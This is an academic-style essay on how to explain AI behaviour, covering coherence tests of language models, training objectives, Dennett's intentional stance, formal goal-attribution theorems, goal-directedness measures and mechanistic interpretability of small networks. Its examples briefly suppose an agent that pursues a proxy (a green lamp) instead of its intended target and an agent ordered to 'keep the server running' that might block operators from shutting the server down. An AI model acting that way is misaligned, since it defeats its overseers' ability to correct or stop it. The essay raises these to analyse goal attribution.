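In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran a harder test on seven current models. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from limited records whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The correct answers are a 0.258 chance that the newspaper is careful, a 0.114 chance of closure if it is, and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307.

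All seven models nearly always passed the simple check that probabilities add up to 1. On the harder test, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the figures implied by their other answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. Other models did worse, and Potash asked some questions in three wordings to find out why. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, while more of Gemini's persisted. Averaging several answers would reduce the variation but not the persistent gap. Ku and colleagues also point out that a failure may come from the phrasing of a question instead of a lack of ability, so it makes sense to reword the question before looking for a deeper cause.

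Sometimes the mistake can also be identified from a violation. In one question, DeepSeek V4-Pro had to estimate how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. It answered 0.6735, exactly the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of which came from one line. The model's answers to the separate questions were all correct and implied the right figure, 0.605, so the error was in the direct answer, which ignored the difference between the lines.

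In general, large gaps were a useful warning of error. Within each model, direct answers with large gaps had two to five times the average error of those with small gaps. Potash notes that this is partly arithmetic, because when two answers to the same question disagree, at least one must be wrong.

### What the objective leaves open

Many algorithms can solve the same problem. A program could decode rot-13 by shifting each letter or by looking up whole words in a list, and the two methods would give the same results unless a word was missing from the list. Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that a training objective constrains the resulting system but doesn't describe it. He compares explaining a system by its objective to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river takes the course it does.

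Calling a language model "just" a next-token predictor causes other problems. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that someone determined to reduce a model to its simplest operation could equally call it a number cruncher. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt the inference some people make that a system which predicts one word at a time can't produce a coherent long text. If a test could distinguish a model's longer passages from real ones, one could use it to improve the model's next-word predictions. Training that leaves little room for improvement on the next word therefore also makes longer passages hard to distinguish from real text, so the training objective predicts this strength as well as weaknesses.

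Later training can change the objective. McCoy and colleagues left out the stage that trains a model to follow instructions because next-word prediction took up most of the training. They called this a conjecture, and after testing o1 they concluded that a full analysis must consider every kind of optimisation applied to a system. In some cases, an analysis based on next-word prediction still applies if the data are changed. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows that, in one simplified mathematical problem, a round of reinforcement learning is equivalent to more next-word prediction on a different mixture of short answers and worked solutions. This result may not hold for all later training.

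The explanation also has to state the objective as the score used in training, not as what the developers hoped it would measure. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes earlier studies in which the score kept rising while the quality of the answers stopped improving or fell. People also often use a model with tools that its training objective doesn't include. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends specifying the whole deployed system for this reason. Its example is GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genetics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

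Finally, training an agent for reward does not make reward its goal. *Making the “stance” explicit* reports this argument from Alex Turner, who criticised researchers for carelessly describing such agents as wanting reward. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching an exit that always has a green lamp beside it. Training would favour an agent that heads for the exit, one that heads for the lamp, and one that has learned a series of turns. The reward explains why training kept the behaviour, but researchers would need further tests to find out whether the agent has a goal and what it is.

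### The part its makers know best

Ku and colleagues reply that the objective is still the best place to start, because a model's developers chose the formula that training minimised. This is a good reason, and the cipher results show that researchers can derive surprising predictions from the objective without access to a model's internals.

Developers have most of this advantage, though. Companies often keep their training data and methods secret, and McCoy and colleagues could say only that o1 had "probably" gone through a large amount of next-word prediction. An outsider who explains a model this way is partly guessing at the objective. If a prediction fails, the derivation may be wrong, or the company may have trained the model on something else.

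## Explaining an agent by its goals and beliefs

Suppose the developers who rewarded an agent for reaching exits with green lamps now test it in a new building, where the exit is halfway along a corridor and the lamp is at the far end. The agent walks past the exit towards the lamp. The training objective doesn't explain why. It seems natural to say that the agent wants to reach the lamp. This explanation is short and predicts what the agent will do in the next building, but it is harder to say what would make it correct.

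### Dennett's procedure

Dennett describes how to build such an explanation in *True Believers*. The steps are roughly these:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. As a first rule, credit it with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out what it ought to want. For people, the list begins with things like survival, food and comfort, and extends to whatever they think will bring these about.
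4. Predict that it will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs.
5. Revise the explanation when the predictions fail. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and then assumes less of it as circumstances require.

Dennett asks anyone who attributes a false belief to an agent to give a special explanation of how the agent came to hold it. For example, a man may wrongly believe there is a snake on a barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one. Without this requirement, an explainer could excuse any failed prediction by attributing a false belief to the agent.

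The requirement doesn't always settle which explanation is right. The agent in the corridor may want to reach the lamp, or it may want to reach an exit and wrongly believe that lamps mark exits. Its training would explain that false belief, since lamps did mark exits throughout training. To test the two explanations, the developers could let the agent carry on after it reaches the lamp. It should stay there if it wants the lamp, but if it wants an exit, it should notice that there isn't one and keep looking.

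Attributing goals and beliefs to an agent can be a very powerful way to predict its behavior. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman's husband phones to say he will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A physicist who tracked every particle could predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and every near-collision on the way.

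Explaining an agent by its goals and beliefs is less good at predicting fine detail. In chess, it often narrows dozens of legal moves down to about half a dozen sensible ones but doesn't identify which one a player will choose. It also doesn't clearly establish what people believe when they deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. Dennett thinks that in such cases there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes.

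Dennett's most disputed claim is that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it is a believer in the fullest sense, with nothing more needed. He applies this strategy to clams, thermostats and even apple trees, which "conclude" that spring has come and blossom too early. He also raises an obvious objection, that his claim would make a lectern a believer. If we suppose that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will keep still.

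Dennett answers that the explanation gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

### A goal for every fixed program

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show that the lectern example generalises widely. They treat a system as a black box that produces an action and receives a sensor reading at each time step. Each action can depend only on earlier actions and readings. They assume that an observer knows the system's whole policy but nothing about its insides.

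The observer then explains the policy by inventing an environment that receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step, the environment also either produces a success signal or doesn't, and the system can't see this signal. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. The environment represents the beliefs and goals the observer attributes to the system, so it need not resemble the system's real surroundings. A policy is optimal for an environment if no other policy has a higher chance of success there, and uniquely optimal if every other policy has a lower chance.

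They prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some environment of this kind if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same history.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove the first half by showing how to construct a suitable environment for any deterministic policy. In this environment, success has a probability of 3/4 at every step as long as the system does exactly what the policy would do. After any deviation, success never occurs again.

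In a short example, a toy car makes two decisions at a crossing. It first waits, then sees a light that is equally likely to be red or green. It goes on red and waits on green. The car and the environment move at the same time, so an action can affect success only starting with the next step. Checking two actions therefore takes three chances of success. A car that makes no mistakes fails only if all three chances fail, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64.

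| What a car does | Chances it gets | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, then goes on red and waits on green | 3 | 98.4% |
| Waits, then acts wrongly on one colour only | 3 or 2, depending on the light | 96.1% |
| Waits, then acts wrongly on both colours | 2 | 93.8% |
| Goes at the start | 1 | 75% |

The car's strange policy is therefore the only optimal policy in this environment. A car has two options at the start, two on red and two on green, so there are eight deterministic policies for these two decisions. For each of the eight, the same recipe produces an environment where that policy is the only optimal one. For a program that runs forever, the checks continue forever.

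The probability doesn't have to be exactly 3/4, but it has to be above 0 and below 1. If success were certain at the first step, nothing the car did afterwards could reduce its chances, and the same would be true if success were impossible. Both colours also have to be possible. If the light were never green, the environment would not test what the car does on green.

The other half of the theorem is that a random policy can tie for best but can never be the only best one. Suppose another car waits and then tosses a coin on red to decide whether to go. In any environment, its chance of success is the average of those of two deterministic cars, one that goes on red and one that doesn't. Here it is the average of 98.4% and 96.1%, or about 97.3%. An average can't be higher than both of its numbers, so at least one of the deterministic cars always does as well or better.

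Even random systems have goals in a trivial sense, because every policy is optimal in an environment where actions don't affect success.

McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense" a no-go theorem. If being an agent only means acting optimally for some goal, agents have no special behaviour that would let us recognise them from outside. The most we can detect is that a system is deterministic, which is also true of a cash register. The result covers every fixed program, including one that produces its "random" numbers from a fixed starting value. The first half of the theorem therefore applies to a language model whose random choices are fixed in advance, but not to one that picks its words by a truly random process.

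The theorem is about systems with unlimited memory. McGregor and colleagues use the problem of the absent-minded driver to show what happens when memory is limited. In a simple version, the driver has to take the second exit to get home but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never turns off, he misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gets him home a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do. A random policy can therefore be uniquely best among those available to a forgetful driver. This suggests that limits on memory or computation might help to separate plausible goals from contrived ones. McGregor and colleagues suspect that an answer lies there, but they have only begun to work on it.

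### One behaviour, many goals

The theorem guarantees at least one environment for each deterministic policy, and usually there are many. We could also explain the toy car by an environment where each correct action gives a one-half chance of success at the next step and a mistake loses only that chance. Two correct actions would give the car a 75% chance of success, and one correct action 50%. The car's actual policy is again the only optimal one, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether a single mistake would be fatal or would only lower its chance of success.

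We can also describe this forgiving environment in two ways. In the first, the car wants to move only when the road is clear but wrongly believes that red means clear. In the second, it wants to drive into traffic and correctly believes that red means other cars are crossing. With suitable initial beliefs about the road, the two cars will act the same in every situation. The framework treats both descriptions as one environment because it doesn't separate goals from beliefs, but anyone deciding whether to let the car onto a public road would want to know which was true.

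Researchers sometimes avoid part of this problem by assuming they know the environment and inferring only the goal, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. McGregor and colleagues point out that the problem is notoriously underspecified even then.

Following a system over time doesn't necessarily settle what its goals and beliefs are either. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at its first step and entering room X, and a 10% chance of failing and entering room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Since the agent only needs to succeed once, it should choose B, even though it is probably in X. One observer could say the agent chose B because it had become certain it was in Y. Another could say it still thought it was probably in X but had nothing left to gain there. McGregor and colleagues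 prove that an observer can continue either kind of account from step to step, using a version of Bayes' rule to update the beliefs attributed to the agent.

Dennett thinks the problem becomes less serious as systems become more complex. An ordinary thermostat hardly has beliefs about temperature in particular, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. But if we let it see people shivering, told it that it was in Winnipeg in December, and had it buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it could do its job in far fewer other settings. For human beings, he thinks the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations is negligible in practice.

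This is plausible, but the theorem still applies. However many senses we give the thermostat, some environment will still reward it for doing exactly what its program makes it do. To rule out this explanation, we need a reason beyond the fact that other explanations also fit.

### Requiring the inside to fit as well

One stricter approach is to look at the system's internal states. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we know how these states change and ask whether we can consistently read them as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must earn rewards without seeing the full state of the world. Under their definition, a system counts as solving a POMDP if the beliefs we assign to its internal states follow Bayes' rule as it receives new information, and its actions are the best ones for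 those beliefs and rewards.

For example, imagine a leak detector whose only memory is a counter. Each hour its sensor either beeps, which raises the counter by one, or stays silent, which lowers it by one. We propose that the counter represents the odds of a leak, which are 1 to 1 at zero, 2 to 1 at one, 4 to 1 at two, and so on. Suppose the sensor beeps two-thirds of the time when there is a leak and one-third of the time when there isn't. By Bayes' rule, a beep should then double the odds and a silent hour should halve them, which matches how the counter changes.

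This interpretation would fail if any silent hour reset the counter to zero. A count of three would mean odds of 8 to 1. One silent hour should reduce them to 4 to 1, but the reset would reduce them to 1 to 1.

The second test is whether the detector's actions fit its beliefs and goals. Suppose it shuts off the water for any hour that begins with the counter at two or more. If a needless hour without water costs $300 and an hour of leaking costs $100, it should shut off the water only when the odds of a leak are above 3 to 1. The odds represented by the counter reach 4 to 1 at two, so the detector passes. It would still pass if all the beeps came from a faulty refrigerator nearby, because Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true.

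These tests rule out some explanations that fit the behaviour, but more than one passes. We could say instead that the sensor is right three-quarters of the time, so that each beep triples the odds, and that a needless hour without water costs $500. The detector should then act when the odds are above 5 to 1. The odds are 3 to 1 after one beep and 9 to 1 after two, so it should still shut off the water at the second beep. Any machine also has a trivial interpretation, in which the world has only one possible state and every action earns the same reward, so its beliefs never have to change whatever it does.

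The tests are too strict in another way. Biehl and Virgo require exact updating by Bayes' rule, and they acknowledge that this excludes systems that only approximate the rule. A trained neural network could therefore fail the tests even if we could predict its behavior very well by attributing beliefs to it.

### Comparing an agent with a device

We can also ask whether a goal explains the behaviour *better* than something else does. Biehl and Virgo contrast their approach with work that compares how well different stances predict a system's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues describe a 2018 study of this kind, in which Orseau and others used Bayesian methods to decide whether a system was an agent or a mere device.

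A made-up case shows how such a comparison works and where it can go wrong. A mouse takes ten two-way turnings in a maze, and each one brings it closer to some cheese. If the mouse wants the cheese and takes the wrong turning one time in ten, the probability of this run is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it turns at random, the probability is about 0.001. But if the mouse is a device that follows a fixed route with 99% accuracy at each turning, and that route is the one we saw, the probability is about 0.90, which is higher than under the goal hypothesis.

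However, there are 1,024 possible fixed routes, and we had no reason to expect this one. If we spread our initial confidence evenly over them, the fixed-route hypothesis gives this run an average probability of 1 in 1,024, the same as turning at random. We also have to average the goal hypothesis over the possible goals. If the mouse could have been trying to reach any of 20 places, and the other 19 lie in quite different directions, the average is about 0.017. The run is then about 18 times more probable under the goal hypothesis than under the fixed-route hypothesis.

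This result depends on which goals we allowed. Suppose we add the goals that McGregor and colleagues' recipe would produce, each of which requires the mouse to take one exact route. There are also 1,024 of these. If we spread our confidence evenly over all 1,044 goals, and still allow one wrong turning in ten, the probability of the mouse's behaviour under the goal hypothesis drops to about 0.0013. Its lead over the device hypothesis shrinks to about 1.3 to 1, so almost all the evidence for a goal disappears even though the mouse's behaviour is the same. McGregor and colleagues make a similar criticism of the 2018 study, which assumed that researchers already had well-defined classes of agents and devices. They doubt that anyone can tell the two apart this way, even in principle.

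One reply is to give simpler goals more initial confidence, so that the contrived ones no longer outweigh the rest. "Reach the cheese" is much simpler to state than a list of ten turns, and it would stay just as short if the maze had a hundred. But simplicity depends on the language we use, and the route would be simpler to state in a vocabulary that had one word for it and none for cheese. The reply is persuasive when the difference in length is large, as it is here, and less so when two ordinary goals compete.

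A better test is to move the cheese. If the mouse wants the cheese, it should now take a different route, which we can write down before we open the gate. The device should take the old route, and so should a mouse whose goal is to take that route. If the mouse goes to the cheese again, someone could invent a more complicated goal that fits both runs, but only after seeing the second run. This is Dennett's complaint about the lectern, and it is a good reason to prefer goals that we state in advance and test in situations we didn't use to choose them.

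### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reviews three such attempts and argues that no objective measure is possible.

MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring how goal-directed a system's behaviour is by how well we can predict its decisions if we assume it is optimising for a stated goal. Random choices score lowest, and uniquely optimal choices score highest. For a mouse at two-way turnings, the score could be the information we gain over guessing at random. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese would score 1 bit per turning, one that does so 90% of the time would score about 0.53, and one that turns at random would score 0.

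A low score might mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed a method for language models that tries to separate the two. They estimate a model's abilities in controlled settings, work out the best that a model with those abilities could do on the full task, and compare this with what it actually does.

Suppose we ask two shopping agents to find the cheapest of ten offers, each on a different website. Separate tests show that the first agent can read all ten websites, but it stops after four. The second can read only four of the websites, and it reads all four. If the cheapest offer is equally likely to be on any of the ten, each agent will see it 40% of the time. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score, even though only the second has done everything it can.

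This distinction helps someone decide whether to give an agent better tools or different instructions. But the test only measures effort towards a goal that the tester chose, and doesn't show what other goals the agent may have. The first shopping agent may have stopped because it had learned to keep its work short, in which case it might be pursuing that goal very well.

Xu and Rivera trained some networks on sparse objectives and others on dense ones, and took sparsity as the mark of goal-directedness. They then trained another program, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart by their internal activity. A probe learns from examples, so the accuracy of its answers depends on whether its makers were right about which examples were goal-directed.

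### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such measurements reflect how well a system fits a particular model of agents and goals, rather than a property of the system itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with cases in which a system can't affect the goal. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way for a mouse to get cheese as any other. A stone that can't move is also doing as well as it can. Such cases would be a serious problem for any measure that counted every optimal system as goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues mostly avoid the problem, because their measure gives a score of zero for any goal that a system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard object that all behaviour then counts as equally goal-directed, but an equal score of zero seems right if no behaviour can make a difference. They add a case in which every direction leads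 the mouse into a black hole, and point out that whether the mouse affects the outcome there depends on how we describe its options.

Their argument about detail is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, it might or might not accept cream cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it and eat it later. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the mouse's past behaviour will often fit the goal with or without it. A measure needs an exact goal, so somebody has to decide when to stop adding conditions.

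Goals are also harder to measure when agents interact. Suppose two mice are competing for the cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To decide which, the first has to model the second, which may be modelling the first. Methods exist for such problems, but they require calculations that grow exponentially and further assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating and what each of them knows. Measuring goals can therefore be impractical in realistic settings, even if the agents do have goals.

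Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system will help identify its goal, because two systems with the same goal may work in completely different ways. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. A mouse might search only for something yellow, but in its surroundings this could amount to searching for cheese. They also cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity in mice that tracked progress through a task. The mice did not need to represent the goal itself to reach it.

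Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and tested whether a probe could identify from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Two kinds of probe did no better than chance. They conclude that the networks do not directly encode goals, but the experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The networks sorted points into groups and did not act in an environment, and Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the probes may be at fault. The experiment also used weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used internal activity.

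They accept that measurement can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings, but they would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents. They recognise that this approach also has a problem, because future uses of agents may differ from those simulated.

### What depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a goal-directedness score describes a relation between a system and a model, but it doesn't follow that every model is equally good. A measurement can depend on a model somebody chose and still not be a matter of opinion, just as whether a key fits a lock depends on both but isn't up to us. Dennett makes a similar distinction when he says that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. If two different interpretations predict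 a person equally well, that is an objective fact too.

*Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) replies to the argument about detail that concepts such as belief have meaning only in approximate theories, and that we destroy them unfairly if we demand an exact answer in every imaginable situation. Dennett jokes about a customer who asks for baked beans and is asked "How many?" The customer wanted beans, but no particular number of them. Similarly, we can be right that the mouse was looking for food even if there is no answer to whether it wanted cheddar in particular. This reply works only when the missing detail doesn't matter. If an agent has orders to "keep the server running", for example, its operators need to know whether it would block them from shutting the server down.

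Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes that a goal is worth ascribing when it unifies behavior that no single mechanism explains. An animal may look for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. These activities probably share no single physiological mechanism that its other activities lack. Saying that the animal is seeking food unifies them and lets us make predictions that we couldn't make otherwise. A simple thermostat does badly by this standard because one mechanism already accounts for everything it does. The goal of taking one exact route also does badly because it doesn't group different kinds of behavior together.

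Another objection is that AI systems only follow algorithms, so any talk of their goals must be false. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies that a correct low-level description doesn't make a higher-level one incorrect. A person is a biological system in which neurons fire, but listing which neurons fire would not get us far in explaining how people vote.

List is more of a realist about agency than Dennett. For Dennett, being predictable from the intentional stance is what makes something an intentional system. List treats a good explanation in terms of goals and beliefs as *evidence* of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but not the ability itself. On List's view, a system could therefore look like an agent in every test so far and turn out not to be one.

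His reply removes an objection to goal explanations in general, but it gives us no way to choose among them. The toy car's desire to drive into traffic is also compatible with a complete description of its circuits. List's test for whether a mental state causes an action helps more. It requires that the agent would not have performed the action without the state, and that with the state it would also perform the action in other, similar circumstances. A person's intention to vote yes passes, because they would not have raised their arm without it, and with it they would have done so even if they had been sitting in a different chair. The exact pattern of activity in their brain doesn't pass so easily, since a slightly different pattern would have had the same result.

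This is easy to try with an AI agent whose goal is in its written instructions. The developers can change the instruction, keep everything else the same and see whether the behaviour changes. It is much harder with the agent in the corridor, because nobody wrote down a goal of reaching lamps that the developers could delete. They can move lamps and exits around, and after a hundred buildings they may predict the agent almost perfectly. But they would still have to assume that whatever produced this pattern will keep producing it in a building unlike any of the hundred, such as one that is on fire and full of green emergency lights. To check that assumption, they would need to know what inside the agent responds to the lamps.

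## Explaining an agent by its internal mechanism

While the agent in the corridor walks, its developers can record the activity of every artificial neuron and overwrite any of the values. As Zednik noted, such access doesn't by itself explain what a system does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think this is why neural networks are so strange to study.

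A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal parts that produce a behaviour and describes what each part does and how they work together. Researchers test it by intervening on the parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) takes this idea of explanation from philosophers of science, who use it to describe explanations in fields such as biology and economics. One of the main attractions of a mechanistic explanation is that it shows what to change to alter the behaviour. For the agent in the corridor, the explanation might be that some neurons respond to green light, and that later neurons combine this signal with the light's position and steer the agent towards the light. The developers could then predict what the agent would do in a burning building full of green emergency lights.

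### Choosing the parts

Single neurons are a less useful starting point than they seem. Early studies of image networks found some that responded to recognisable things, such as vertical edges, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Williams and colleagues describe the usual hypothesis about why, called superposition. It holds that a network can represent more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own pattern of activity across many neurons. The patterns overlap only slightly, so they rarely interfere with one another.

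Researchers call these patterns features. They also use the word for whatever the pattern stands for, so a "lamp feature" can mean either a pattern of activity in the network or something about the lamp.

A list of features still doesn't explain behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it describes what a network represents at each stage but not how the network combines and transforms this information. Researchers therefore look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that includes at least one path from input to output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats neurons, features and circuits as compatible objects of study because they describe the same computation at different scales.

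Behaviour still matters when researchers study an agent's internal mechanism. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers can establish what a part is for only by finding out what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole system. An agent's unexpected mistakes can also suggest which algorithm to look for.

### Two ways to build the explanation

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's methods into two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find the circuit responsible for a behaviour and then work out what it does. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then look for where the network carries it out.

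*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes a good example of the where-then-what strategy. Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. For each neuron in the first five layers, they generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They used these images to sort the neurons into families, such as line detectors and curve detectors, and then traced the connections of the curve detectors back towards the input. The circuit they found has about 50,000 weights, but they could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Simple edge filters feed neurons that detect rough lines, these feed neurons that detect lines and rough curves, and these feed the curve detectors.

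Another possible explanation was that the neurons detected particular curved objects rather than curves in general. The researchers tested this with artificial curves and found that changing the fill or the colour made no difference. One of them then built a new curve detector by setting all the weights by hand, following the researchers' explanation, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, because a detector built from a wrong explanation would probably have behaved differently.

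Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, divides such an investigation into three steps. Researchers break the behaviour down into smaller functions (decomposition), find the part that performs each function (localisation), and put the system back together to see whether it works (recomposition).

The what-then-where strategy starts with a candidate algorithm. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose candidates, so researchers usually think of a few themselves. If the network uses an algorithm that nobody thought of, this strategy won't find it.

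### A network small enough to check by hand

Both strategies need a way to score an explanation, and the scores are easiest to understand in a tiny network. The XOR function gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For example, a staircase light with a switch at each end can be wired to come on when exactly one switch is up.

We can compute XOR with two neurons. The first adds the inputs. The second adds them and subtracts 1, but never goes below 0. The output is the first neuron's activity minus twice the second's, and we count anything above one half as a 1.

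| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

**Circuit error** is the share of inputs for which a circuit, run without the rest of the network, gives a different answer from the full network. If we keep only the first neuron, the circuit matches the full network on the first three rows but not on the last, so its error is 1/4.

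Now suppose we propose an algorithm for the whole network. It computes whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then outputs 1 if OR is true and AND is false. We think the first neuron represents OR and the second represents AND. To make this precise, we need a **mapping**, a rule that translates neuron activity into values of the algorithm's variables. In our mapping, OR is false when the first neuron's activity is 0 and true when it is 1 or 2.

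A mapping is consistent if running the next step of the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the next step of the algorithm.

An **interchange intervention** tests whether the network actually uses the neuron in the way we propose:

1. We run the network on one input, called the source, and record the first neuron's activity. For the source 1, 1 it is 2.
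2. We run the network on another input, called the base, but overwrite the first neuron's activity with the recorded value. For the base 0, 0 the second neuron stays at 0, so the output is 2, which counts as 1.
3. We make the same swap in the algorithm. OR is true, because we took it from the source, and AND is false, because we took it from the base. The algorithm gives 1, which matches the network.

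**Interchange intervention accuracy** is the share of all pairs of base and source for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Our network has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs. The outputs match on all of them, so the accuracy is 1, and it is also 1 if we swap the second neuron instead.

The table also fits another explanation. The first neuron's activity always equals the number of inputs that are 1, so the neuron may count them, and the network may then check whether the count is exactly one. In the swap above, this algorithm gives 0, because the count is 2, but the network gives 1. Across all 16 pairs, the algorithm and the network agree only 11 times. An interpretation can therefore match a neuron's activity perfectly and still be wrong about how the network uses it.

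The counting algorithm does pass if we treat the count as stored in both neurons together. Overwriting both neurons replaces everything the output depends on, so the network always gives the source's answer, as the counting algorithm predicts. Our network therefore has at least two perfect explanations. They may be compatible, because the count determines both OR and AND.

### Counting the explanations of XOR

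Méloux and colleagues wanted to know how often the explanations conflict. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests. They treat two explanations as incompatible if they have the same aim and come from the same strategy, but name different algorithms or put the algorithm in different parts of the network.

Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three neurons each so that the network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. For the what-then-where strategy, they tested two algorithms by searching the network for every place where each would fit.

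| What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Circuits with zero error | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations of each circuit | 535.8 on average |
| Interpretations of all the circuits together | 45,543 |
| Algorithms with perfect interchange accuracy | Both of the two they tested |
| Places where these algorithms fit perfectly | 159 |

In another XOR example, they found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. They also tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length, and four fitted the network perfectly.

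One circuit in that example helps show where so many interpretations come from. It contains a neuron that receives two signals. The first signal is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and the second is 1 only if both inputs are 0. Méloux and colleagues found that the neuron could be computing OR on the two signals or just copying the first. These interpretations imply different outputs only when the first signal is 0 and the second is 1, which never happens because the inputs can't both be 1 and both be 0 at the same time.

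We could create the missing combination by taking each signal from a different run. The neuron would then activate if it computes OR and stay inactive if it copies the first signal. Researchers can resolve some ambiguities by combining tests in this way, but all 159 places in the table had already passed the interchange test.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm fitted rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which they found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one place where an algorithm fitted perfectly, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. If anything, the counts are too low, because the researchers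 ignored algorithms whose steps are spread over several neurons when they searched for interpretations.

More encouragingly, networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Large models have to do many things, so they might also have fewer explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. They accept that large language models may be different, but say someone would have to show why.

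### When the mapping can be anything

The mapping in our XOR example was simple because each variable had its own neuron. When researchers think a variable is spread across many neurons, they use an alignment map, which recombines the neurons' activity into new quantities. The recombination is usually linear, meaning each new quantity is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities. The researchers swap one of these quantities and then convert the result back into neural activity.

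Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens without this restriction. They study causal abstraction, the general theory behind interchange interventions. In this theory, a simpler algorithm describes a network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets these conditions:

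- One could list all the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

This happens because the activity in each layer still contains all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can recover the input from that activity and compute the algorithm's variable directly. After the swap, it can produce whatever activity makes the rest of the network give the required output. Since the map itself is carrying out the algorithm, the perfect score is almost no evidence about the network.

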